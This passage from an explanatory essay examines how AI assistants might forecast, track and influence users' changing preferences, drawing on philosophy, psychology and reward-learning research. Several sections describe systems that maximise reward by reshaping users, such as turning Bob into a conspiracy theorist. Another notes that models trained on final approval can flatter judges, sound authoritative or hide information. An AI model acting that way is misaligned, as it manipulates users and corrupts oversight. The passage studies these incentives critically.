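L. A. Paul answers that a decision made this way isn't authentic, because it leaves out the person's own perspective and gives her "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Pettigrew thinks this confuses two kinds of deference. A person who settles a moral question by following convention learns nothing about her own values, but she does learn about them when she asks parents how they feel, because their reactions are evidence of how she would react.

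That seems right as far as the evidence goes. But L. A. Paul's objection is stronger when an assistant gathers the evidence, because Aneri might then get a recommendation about the rest of her life that she can't check by imagining the result.

The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose view Pettigrew discusses at length, thinks that high-stakes decisions should rest on probabilities that amount to knowledge. Statistics about all parents don't meet this standard, because parents who resemble Pettigrew more closely may feel differently. If $p$ is the share of people like him who would value parenthood at −12, and the ratio between the other two groups stays fixed, the expected utility is $4 - 16p$, so he should apply only if $p$ is below 25%. If all he knows is that $p$ lies between 20% and 40%, a permissive rule allows either choice because each is best for some value in that range, while a strict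 rule allows neither because neither is best for every value.

Pettigrew responds by including this uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose he is anxious, and thinks it equally likely that 30% or 50% of anxious people would value parenthood at −12. He should then use 40%, which gives −2.4. He also points out that doctors face the same difficulty with ordinary treatments, so it isn't special to transformative experiences. An assistant could easily do these calculations if it had reports from enough people who resembled the user and had made the choice.

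### How well people forecast their own tastes

The assistant could also just ask Aneri how she expects to feel. One reason for caution is projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present tastes more than they will. In 2003, George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed a simple model of it:

$$U_{\text{forecast}} = (1-\alpha)\,U_{\text{later}} + \alpha\,U_{\text{now}}$$

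An $\alpha$ of 0 means a perfect forecast, and an $\alpha$ of 1 means the person expects no change. If Aneri's $\alpha$ is 0.5, she will forecast 6.5 for police work, halfway between 3 and 10. The officer then needs 57% of the weight for police work to win, instead of 29%. An assistant that uses her forecast without correcting it therefore unintentionally gives her present self extra influence.

An experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, published in 1998, shows the bias. They asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. Among people who would get it in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, 78% of those who were hungry when asked chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had recently eaten. Both groups were choosing for the same time of day, so the difference must come from how hungry they were when they chose.

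*The End of History Illusion* (2013), by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, is the best-known evidence on how well people predict changes in their preferences over a decade. It surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. People of all ages predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In a separate test, people would pay \$129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only \$80 to see a band now that had been their favourite ten years ago.

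Critics object that the main comparison relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers checked the personality results against a survey that had measured the same people about ten years apart, but they had no such check for values and tastes.

Another problem is that people can predict little change without being biased. Suppose Alice's liking for city life is equally likely to rise or fall by two points. Her best single forecast is that it will stay the same, even though she knows it will change. The snack experiment avoids this problem because it compares people in different states choosing for the same later moment.

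A newer dataset will allow better tests. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) had 160 people rate 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale in seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants also forecast their later ratings, so researchers can compare the two for each person. Li and colleagues note that projection bias would make the forecasts vary less over time than the actual ratings. But unbiased people would also forecast little change if they couldn't tell which way their preferences would move, so a good test has to look for errors in a predictable direction.

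Participants also named an event they expected in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, before and after. For 17.5% of the 470 events that took place or were under way, two to five of the six ratings shifted by at least three points. With a two-point threshold, the figure was 45.7%. These estimates leave out events that people cancelled or delayed, so we can't tell how often ratings would have shifted that much anyway. The sample was also unusual, since 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

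### Forecasts about illness and disability

People also overestimate how much a misfortune will harm them and underestimate their ability to adapt, according to research summarised in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025). This is partly because they focus on the misfortune itself and forget the rest of their lives, and partly because they don't foresee how they will cope.

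In a 1978 study, David Sackett and George Torrance used the time trade-off to value life on kidney dialysis. Members of the public gave it a score of 0.39, whereas dialysis patients gave it 0.56. The healthy people may have accurately reported how much they would now give up to avoid dialysis, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean they made a mistake. If illness changes what people value, the public's score could be right for a person's present self and the patients' score right for their later self.

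Jason Riis and colleagues came closer to isolating forecasting error in a 2005 study that measured mood. 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people recorded how they felt several times a day for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, but healthy people predicted that they would feel much worse on dialysis. This is strong evidence that people forecast moods badly. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because a patient can be cheerful most of the day and still be willing to give up a great deal to be well again.

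An assistant therefore shouldn't treat a healthy person's dread of disability as a measure of her utility if she became disabled. Asking people who live with the disability is better, though some of them may have changed how they use the rating scale as well as how they feel.

### What the kidney study can and can't separate

Researchers can have trouble telling a change of preference from noise, even when they ask people the same question repeatedly. This difficulty arises in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, where people changed their answer to a repeated pair of hypothetical patients 6–20% of the time on average. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. The researchers shuffled the order of these facts and of the patients each time to make the six repeated pairs hard to recognise.

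The researchers split the 404 participants at the median on two measures: how consistently each person answered the repeated pairs, and how similar the models fitted to their separate sessions were. On both measures, 147 people were stable and 153 were unstable. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points, but this model predicted every group less accurately than the personal models did.

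Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone randomly chooses patient A 80% of the time, even a perfect model of her will be wrong 20% of the time. Training a model on one session and testing it on later ones gives stronger evidence of real change in preferences. In three of the four comparisons, errors for the unstable group rose significantly as more questions went by.

The order of a person's answers can also help distinguish a change in preference from noise. Suppose Alice answers the same question six times, choosing A three times and then B three times. If she were flipping a coin, the probability of that exact sequence would be 1/64. If she changed her mind exactly once, at a random point between two answers, and was equally likely to start with either option, it would be 1/10. So the sequence is evidence that she changed her mind. But most people's answers are less clear-cut, and a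 few repetitions can't rule out a mixture of change and noise.

Choices also can't show why someone's preferences changed. If the participants who came to consider fewer factors were just bored, an assistant should trust their earlier answers, but if they had thought the matter through, it should trust the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that systems need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. Stated reasons can be wrong too, but they are evidence of why a preference changed.

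People who completed all five sessions took about 201 hours on average from start to finish, or just over eight days, which is far too short to support conclusions about years. If a rating on a seven-point scale drifted by a hundredth of a point per day, it would move less than a tenth of a point in eight days, too little for anyone to notice, and more than three and a half points in a year. But large swings during the study might also cancel out over a longer period. The study also recorded only which patient people chose, not how strongly they preferred that patient.

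### Simulating a particular person

Language models offer another way to predict what someone would say. Researchers give a model a description of a person, built from interviews or earlier survey answers, and have it answer new questions as that person would. In a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, simulations of the participants reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

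Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show why such figures can mislead. If most people rate city life at about 5 out of 7, a model that predicts 5 for everyone will usually be close, even though it uses no information about Alice. An assistant needs to predict how Alice's rating will differ from the average.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) put more than 500 questions to about 2,000 people and later repeated some of them. Across 17 tasks, people matched their own earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this test from the data, simulated people reached 89.0% of the accuracy that real people achieved when they repeated their answers. Predicting the average answer for everyone did better, reaching 92.6% of real people's accuracy.

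They then looked only at deviations from the average, on 49 questions that people had answered twice, about four weeks apart:

| Part of the variation in people's deviations | Share |
|---|---|
| Stable, specific to the question | 54.8% |
| Stable, a tendency to answer higher or lower on everything | 6.4% |
| Changed between the two occasions | 38.8% |

The simulations accounted for 5.3% of the total variation, out of a possible 61.2%. They recovered about a tenth of the stable, question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it. So most of what the simulations missed was real information about the person.

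Attempts to improve the simulations achieved little. In a related dataset, adding a person's full survey record to the model's instructions raised the share it explained from 0.1% to 4.4%. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better with the same kind of record. Two models recovered less of the question-specific part after researchers trained them further on human answers. Newer models are now available and may do better, but they should also be tested on how well they predict deviations.

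A much simpler method did better. Ahn and colleagues fitted a standard regression to other participants' records and their answers to the same question. It explained 15.4% of the variation in the data, compared with 5.3% for the simulations. This supports Pettigrew's suggestion to learn from people who have had the experience. Asking many officers and adjusting for how Aneri differs from them may predict how she would feel as an officer better than having a language model play her.

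Four weeks is a short interval, and the simulations predicted what people would say at about the same stage of life. Predicting Alice's tastes in ten years is harder, because some of the tastes that stay stable over weeks will change by then. The ratings record how much people like or agree with something, which is more information than a ranking, but they don't provide a common scale.

### Keeping up with a changing user

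Noticing that a preference has already changed is easier than forecasting the change. Li and colleagues tested this with *HorizonBench*, a set of 4,245 questions about simulated users who each have six months of conversations. In one example, a user likes to discuss philosophy through probing questions. She then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice, but never says so. The model has to pick the reply that suits her now from five options. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference.

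The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Chance is 20%, but several models scored below it because the researchers had removed questions that five models could answer without the history. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, though only by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they were wrong, they picked the outdated preference 29% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors were spread evenly.

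On a smaller test of 200 questions about changed preferences, two newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, answered 63.5% and 28.5% correctly when given the full history. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help, so finding the right passage wasn't the main difficulty. Their scores rose by 11 and 22 points, respectively, when those conversations included an added sentence stating the change. An assistant could often get such a sentence by asking the user whether her preference had changed.

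The test is limited because a language model generated the change each event would cause in each user. A correct answer therefore matches that model's prediction of how, for example, a promotion would affect someone. In a check of 60 questions, a majority of three human annotators chose the intended new preference 87% of the time when shown the old preference and the user's messages about the event, but real people don't always change in the way others expect. The test also only requires choosing the reply that fits best, so a model could get full marks without estimating how strongly the user wants anything.

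Asking real users again later avoids having to invent how their preferences change. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser-based system that asks people to judge an AI answer when they receive it and again later, when they may have seen its consequences. In a two-week trial with eight people, the immediate and delayed judgements differed. The trial was too small to show how often this happens, but the method gives a learner direct evidence of what people think later.

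### Talking to a generated future self

Poonsiriwong and colleagues recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were facing a decision, such as whether to go to graduate school or get a job. Most of them spent at least seven minutes talking to one or more AI avatars with an aged version of their face and a clone of their voice. Each avatar claimed to have lived with one of the options for 30 years. A control group thought the decision over in their usual way.

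Of the people who met an avatar for each of their two options, 34.2% changed their choice, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Another group also met a third avatar, for an option the system had generated from their goals and values. In this group, 20% chose the generated option, compared with 2.7% of the control group who moved to an alternative of their own. Meeting a single avatar seemed to push people towards its option, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.068 and p = 0.054).

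The researchers also measured people's confidence, their inner conflict about the decision and how connected they felt to their future selves. The avatars didn't reduce conflict or increase connectedness significantly more than ordinary reflection did. In *Future You* (2025), Albrecht, Yin and colleagues compared text, voice and avatar versions of a future self, measuring felt connection, engagement, trust and persuasion. These are all effects on the present person, so an assistant can't learn from them what she will want later, or how much.

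Poonsiriwong and colleagues say that their avatars are simulations and can't predict how a life will turn out. They also instructed the language model to show how each option could lead to a good outcome. An avatar's contentment with graduate school is therefore no evidence that the participant would be content there, and an assistant that treated it as the later self's preference would be relying on text it had generated itself.

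## When the system can change the preferences it is meant to satisfy

An assistant can make its forecast of someone's later preferences come true by changing the person. Suppose Alice's assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied in the end than urging her to eat well. If its goal is her later satisfaction, it should soothe her and order burgers for her. Carroll and colleagues point out that she would then be truly satisfied, although the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

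### Rewards that depend on the person's state of mind

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, the system takes an action $a_t$, and it receives a reward $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state" $\theta_t$, which covers whatever affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change the person as well as the world:

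$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. One event can now have several scores, and the model doesn't determine which one counts. The designer has to choose an objective, which gives a single score to the whole history of events and the person's cognitive state at each step. If one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, it is the natural choice, although some objectives can still favour a different policy. If there is no such policy, the case is "normatively ambiguous".

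Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system influences someone by comparing how her preferences change with how they would have changed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it makes her preferences develop differently than they would have under inaction. The change can be a side effect. The definition depends on what "doing nothing" means, which isn't always clear. For a recommender system, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and concede that this is somewhat arbitrary.

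### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two selves score the actions as follows:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | 100 | −100 |

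Suppose the system adds up the rewards over $H$ steps and lets Bob score each step as he is at the time. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, it gets −100 for the first step and 100 for each later one. If it always does nothing, it gets 10 per step. So influencing him pays when

$$-100 + 100(H-1) > 10H$$

Over two steps, influencing Bob scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, influencing him scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, so the system should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist even though he strongly objects beforehand.

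Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for permanent changes between two reward functions. If the person's average reward after the change can be higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. This holds however much reward is lost at first, because the higher average will make up for the loss over a long enough future.

One might therefore want systems to plan only a step or two ahead. This would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. For example, clickbait brings more reward now but makes users disillusioned with the recommendations later. A system that plans only one step ahead keeps serving clickbait because it doesn't account for that later loss, which a system with a longer horizon can do. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

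The result for Bob also depends on how we compare his two selves' rewards. Suppose we multiply the conspiracy theorist's rewards by 0.1. He still ranks every policy as before, but influence now scores $-100 + 10(H-1)$, which is 110 less than inaction for any $H$. Subtracting 95 from each of his original rewards also makes inaction score higher, because he then gives only 5 to each step of conspiracy theories, while inaction earns 10 per step. As in Aneri's choice of career, the system needs a common zero as well as a common unit, because its actions determine which self will give the scores.

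Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that adding up such rewards assumes the selves are comparable, but take no position on whether that is true. They chose Bob's numbers rather than measuring them, using values he might plausibly report if asked to score each action in each state of mind.

Natural Bob may really hate the prospect of becoming a conspiracy theorist even if he doesn't report a penalty large enough to prevent it. Choosing a penalty for that purpose would mean setting his score to outvote his other self, who could do the same. If natural Bob raised the penalty to 10,000, the conspiracy theorist could raise his reward in response, and neither would have any reason to stop.

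### Serving the person as he was at the start

If the system scores everything by the person's initial preferences, it gains nothing by producing a self who is easier to please. This protects natural Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one. Even if he happened to recover, it would show him more conspiracy theories against his wishes. Retraining the system at intervals on his latest preferences may not help, because a Bob kept in that state would ask for more conspiracy theories.

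An assistant with this objective can still have reason to change someone. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. If the assistant serves his initial preferences, it will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates each step of his new life −10. His later ratings don't count under this objective, so there is no limit on how much he may suffer.

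Carroll and colleagues give another example in more numerical detail. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so his assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. By his initial standards, this raises his score from −1 to 0. But once he is anxious, Charlie scores his situation at −5, partly because he has missed his new target and partly because he is worried.

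A system may need to do little to influence someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a human player can put onions in pots or deliver finished dishes, and comes to enjoy whichever task she does more often. Each dish takes three onions, so a player who enjoys handling onions can collect more reward than one who enjoys deliveries. If she starts out enjoying only deliveries, a robot that maximises her enjoyment at each moment has a reason to block the plates until she switches to onions and comes to enjoy them. A robot that serves her initial preferences has a reason to block the onions so that she never learns to like them.

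### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last column of this table applies the earlier distinction between the unit and the zero of a scale:

| Objective | Who judges each moment | Influence it can reward | How it fails | What the selves' scales must share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at that moment | Making the person easier to please | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist | Unit and zero |
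| Final reward | The self at the end | Anything that produces an approving final self | Ignores all earlier objections | Unit and zero |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Preserving that self, or changes that serve its goals | Can trap Bob and make Derek miserable | Nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves who would have existed without the system | Changes that serve those selves' goals | Still pushes Derek into poetry | Unit |
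| Constrained real-time reward | The self at that moment, who must develop as if the system weren't there | None | Rules out good influence and often all action | Unit |
| Myopic reward | The self at that moment, with no thought for later steps | Changes that pay off at once | Serves clickbait and can't plan | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | One self chosen by the designer | Changes that serve that self's goals | The designer has to know which self is right | Nothing |
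| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Changes that no self ranks below inaction | Often permits only inaction | Nothing |

The natural shifts and constrained objectives require a common unit whenever they add up scores from several selves. They don't require a common zero, because the same mix of selves gives the scores whatever the system does. Final reward uses only one self's scores for each history, but different policies can produce different final selves, so the system still has to compare different selves' scores.

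Existing training methods resemble several of these objectives. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually add up clicks or other engagement as it happens, which is close to real-time reward. Developers of language models usually ask people to compare answers after reading them, which is closer to final reward. A model can then do well by flattering its judges, sounding authoritative or hiding information, as long as they approve in the end. Final reward permits influence the most. It favours converting Bob even when the system plans only one step ahead, because Bob as a conspiracy theorist rates the conversion 100, while natural Bob would have rated inaction only 10.

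### Requiring every self to agree

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability". A policy $\pi$ has this property if every self the person could become expects at least as much from it as from inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The system picks a policy that passes and that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. To do this, it only needs to know how each self ranks the policies, including those with uncertain results, not whether one self cares more than another.

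Only inaction passes in Bob's case, since natural Bob objects to conspiracy theories, and the same is true in Derek's case. *Constructive Alignment* criticises the rule, arguing that it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious. They suggest that if a system can't do anything that all of a person's selves would welcome, its designers should perhaps reconsider whether to build it.

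The rule can also allow too much. In the paper's list of best policies, ParetoUD lets the assistant persuade Charlie to aim for three units of water. Each possible Charlie would rather drink two units than one, so none of them objects. But the assistant gets him to drink more by turning him into an anxious person. He rates his life −1 before the assistant persuades him and −5 afterwards. If the two scores are comparable, the policy makes him worse off. The rule doesn't account for the effect of becoming anxious because each self compares only the two amounts of water, from its own state of mind.

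### The same numbers with the opposite verdict

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general objective of this kind could always give the right answer. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want. Once she has energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired.

Diana's rewards are exactly the same as Bob's, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "energised" in place of "conspiracy theorist". Many people would favour natural Bob's preferences but energised Diana's. If they are right, no objective that depends only on the rewards and how they change can be right in both cases.

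Carroll and colleagues agree that their argument relies partly on the model leaving out relevant facts, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false. But they think designers will struggle to list everything relevant in advance, and that real reward learning could easily produce similar numbers for cases that call for opposite treatment. So even an assistant that knew exactly what each self wants would also need to know something about how one self turns into the other, and whether that kind of change is acceptable.

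### When a nudge is acceptable

Governments face a version of this problem when they "nudge" people by changing how they present a choice without removing any options. For example, a library cafeteria might list the healthy dishes first. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and enough time to reflect.

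L. A. Paul and Sunstein later raised a problem with this test. If a government nudges someone into adopting a child, he will probably come to love the child and be glad of the nudge, but only because the nudge changed his values. It seems natural to ask for his approval beforehand as well. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows why this isn't enough with two imaginary people:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
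|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent would approve of the nudge both before and after it, because he always slightly prefers being a parent. But adopting would take him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12. Pettigrew thinks it would be better for him to stay child-free, even if he slightly regretted it.

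ParetoUD would make the same mistake if these were the only selves involved, because both rank parenthood above inaction. We can see the harm only by comparing the later self's 12 with the 120 of the self who would have stayed child-free, and ParetoUD can't make this comparison without a common scale.

Pettigrew's solution is to apply the test to the weighted average of a person's selves that he recommends for personal decisions. A nudge is legitimate if the person's averaged utilities favour it both before and after. Suppose each parent initially gives his present self three times as much weight as his future self. For the happy parent, adopting scores

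$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 128 = 38$$

and staying child-free scores 12, since his values wouldn't change. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores 99 and staying child-free scores 120. So the government may nudge the happy parent, provided that his averaged utilities still favour adopting afterwards, but not the unhappy one.

The happy parent passes the first half of the test easily. His future self values parenthood so highly that adopting beats staying child-free as long as that self has more than 1/30 of the weight. This is a concern for using the test on AI systems, because if a system could make people love an outcome enough, almost any fixed weight on the later self would justify the system's influence. Pettigrew lets people give little or no weight to a self whose values they reject, but a system that can change someone's preferences may also be able to change those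 weights.

### Who does the influencing

Often a person hasn't decided how much weight to give their present and future preferences. Pettigrew thinks it is then legitimate to nudge them only if they would have chosen weights that favoured the nudge, had they thought about it. Evidence for this will usually be statistical, for instance that nearly everyone like them who has considered the question gives the same answer. Pettigrew doesn't think relying on such evidence denies anyone's freedom, since people may freely make similar choices for good reasons.

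If there is no fact about how the person would have set the weights, one might object that a nudge violates his autonomy. Pettigrew finds this unconvincing on some accounts of autonomy, because the happy parent endorses his new values on reflection. He is troubled instead that a government would be shaping its citizens' goals. He compares this to party political propaganda in schools, and suggests that the objection may extend to any actor with a lot of power over someone's life. A company whose assistant advises millions of people could well be such an actor, which would give it a reason for restraint in shaping users' goals even where each user would end up content.

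A nudger may also disagree with the person about what is rational. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into his pension and doesn't want to raise this to £200, because he cares very little about his retired self. The nudger thinks such heavy discounting is irrational. Pettigrew would allow the nudge if the person holds his view only because someone misled him about the arguments. But if he knows the arguments and still disagrees, the nudger should almost always respect his view. An assistant that followed this advice could tell Alice what research says about people who discount the future as she does, but couldn't quietly correct for her discounting.

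Alice's case is different because she asked for the interference. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, discusses someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that once he logs on, he will want to stay for thirty. He can install an app that logs him off after five. If autonomy belongs to each self, the app reduces the later self's autonomy by removing the option he would have chosen. If it belongs to the whole person, he is using his autonomy to direct his own life. An assistant that refuses to order Alice's burger plays the same role as the app, so whether it respects her autonomy depends on whether we mean the autonomy of each self or of the whole person.

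Appealing to what a person would endorse on reflection raises a similar question about when they must endorse it. If people only have to endorse their preferences while they hold them, an addict may count as autonomous. If they have to endorse them in advance, many parents don't count as autonomous, since they wouldn't have endorsed their new values before having children. Pettigrew sets out these problems without offering solutions.

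### Rules for how preferences may change

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that an assistant should follow standards that suit its role, as a good human assistant does, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. It would admit when it is unsure what a person values, and in a hard choice it would help her understand the options without claiming to know which is best. It would let her values change through exploration, reflection, deliberate effort or even drift, but wouldn't manipulate or restrict them.

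This proposal fits many everyday cases well. If Aneri asks about joining the police, an assistant following it would describe how the job tends to change people and leave the decision to her. The proposal is less helpful when the assistant can't avoid taking sides, as when Alice's two requests conflict. It also requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes of value, and the paper concedes that it isn't obvious how to do this.

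*Constructive Alignment* tries to state some of the limits mathematically. The system pursues its best estimate of the person's true well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

- It mustn't create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The person's final self must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- It may move her preferences only so far, and only so fast, from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
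- It mustn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The rule about beliefs can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, using the kind of information that the rewards alone left out. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob makes his beliefs less accurate, whereas nudging Diana to exercise needn't mislead her about anything.

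Endorsement by the final self is a weaker safeguard. It would stop the assistant from making Derek a miserable poet, since Derek the poet would reject the result. But conspiracy-theorist Bob would endorse his own conversion. The unhappy parent's case would pass too, because a change fails the test only if the final self would have preferred some readily available alternative, and he still prefers having the child. The other constraints, or the estimate of well-being, would have to rule out these cases.

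The limit on influence is meant to catch changes that go too far, but as written it has a gap. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under the baseline:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\pi_0$ is the baseline and $d$ is a measure of distance. Suppose Alice's liking for city life would stay at 5 out of 7 under the baseline. A system equally likely to push it up to 7 or down to 3 leaves the average at 5, so the formula gives an influence of zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence, because it compares the probabilities of all the ways her preferences might develop.

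The baseline is also a choice. For a tutoring system, *Constructive Alignment* suggests the right comparison may be a human tutor instead of no tutor. If a system helps someone recover from addiction, comparing it with doing nothing would count her recovery as influence to be limited. The paper leaves open the baseline, the measure of distance and all the limits, and says each reflects a moral commitment as well as empirical assumptions.

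Developers have to make some of these choices in the rules they write for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists as one of its aims that models be "aligned with the needs of users and developers". On its own, this aim is compatible with most of the eight objectives, because Alice's needs look different to her present and later selves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that as AI systems become more capable, people need to know what trade-offs those systems embody. One such trade-off is whether an assistant follows Alice's latest request or her earlier one. A rule telling the assistant to consider her long-term interests would still have to specify which of her selves decides what those interests are.
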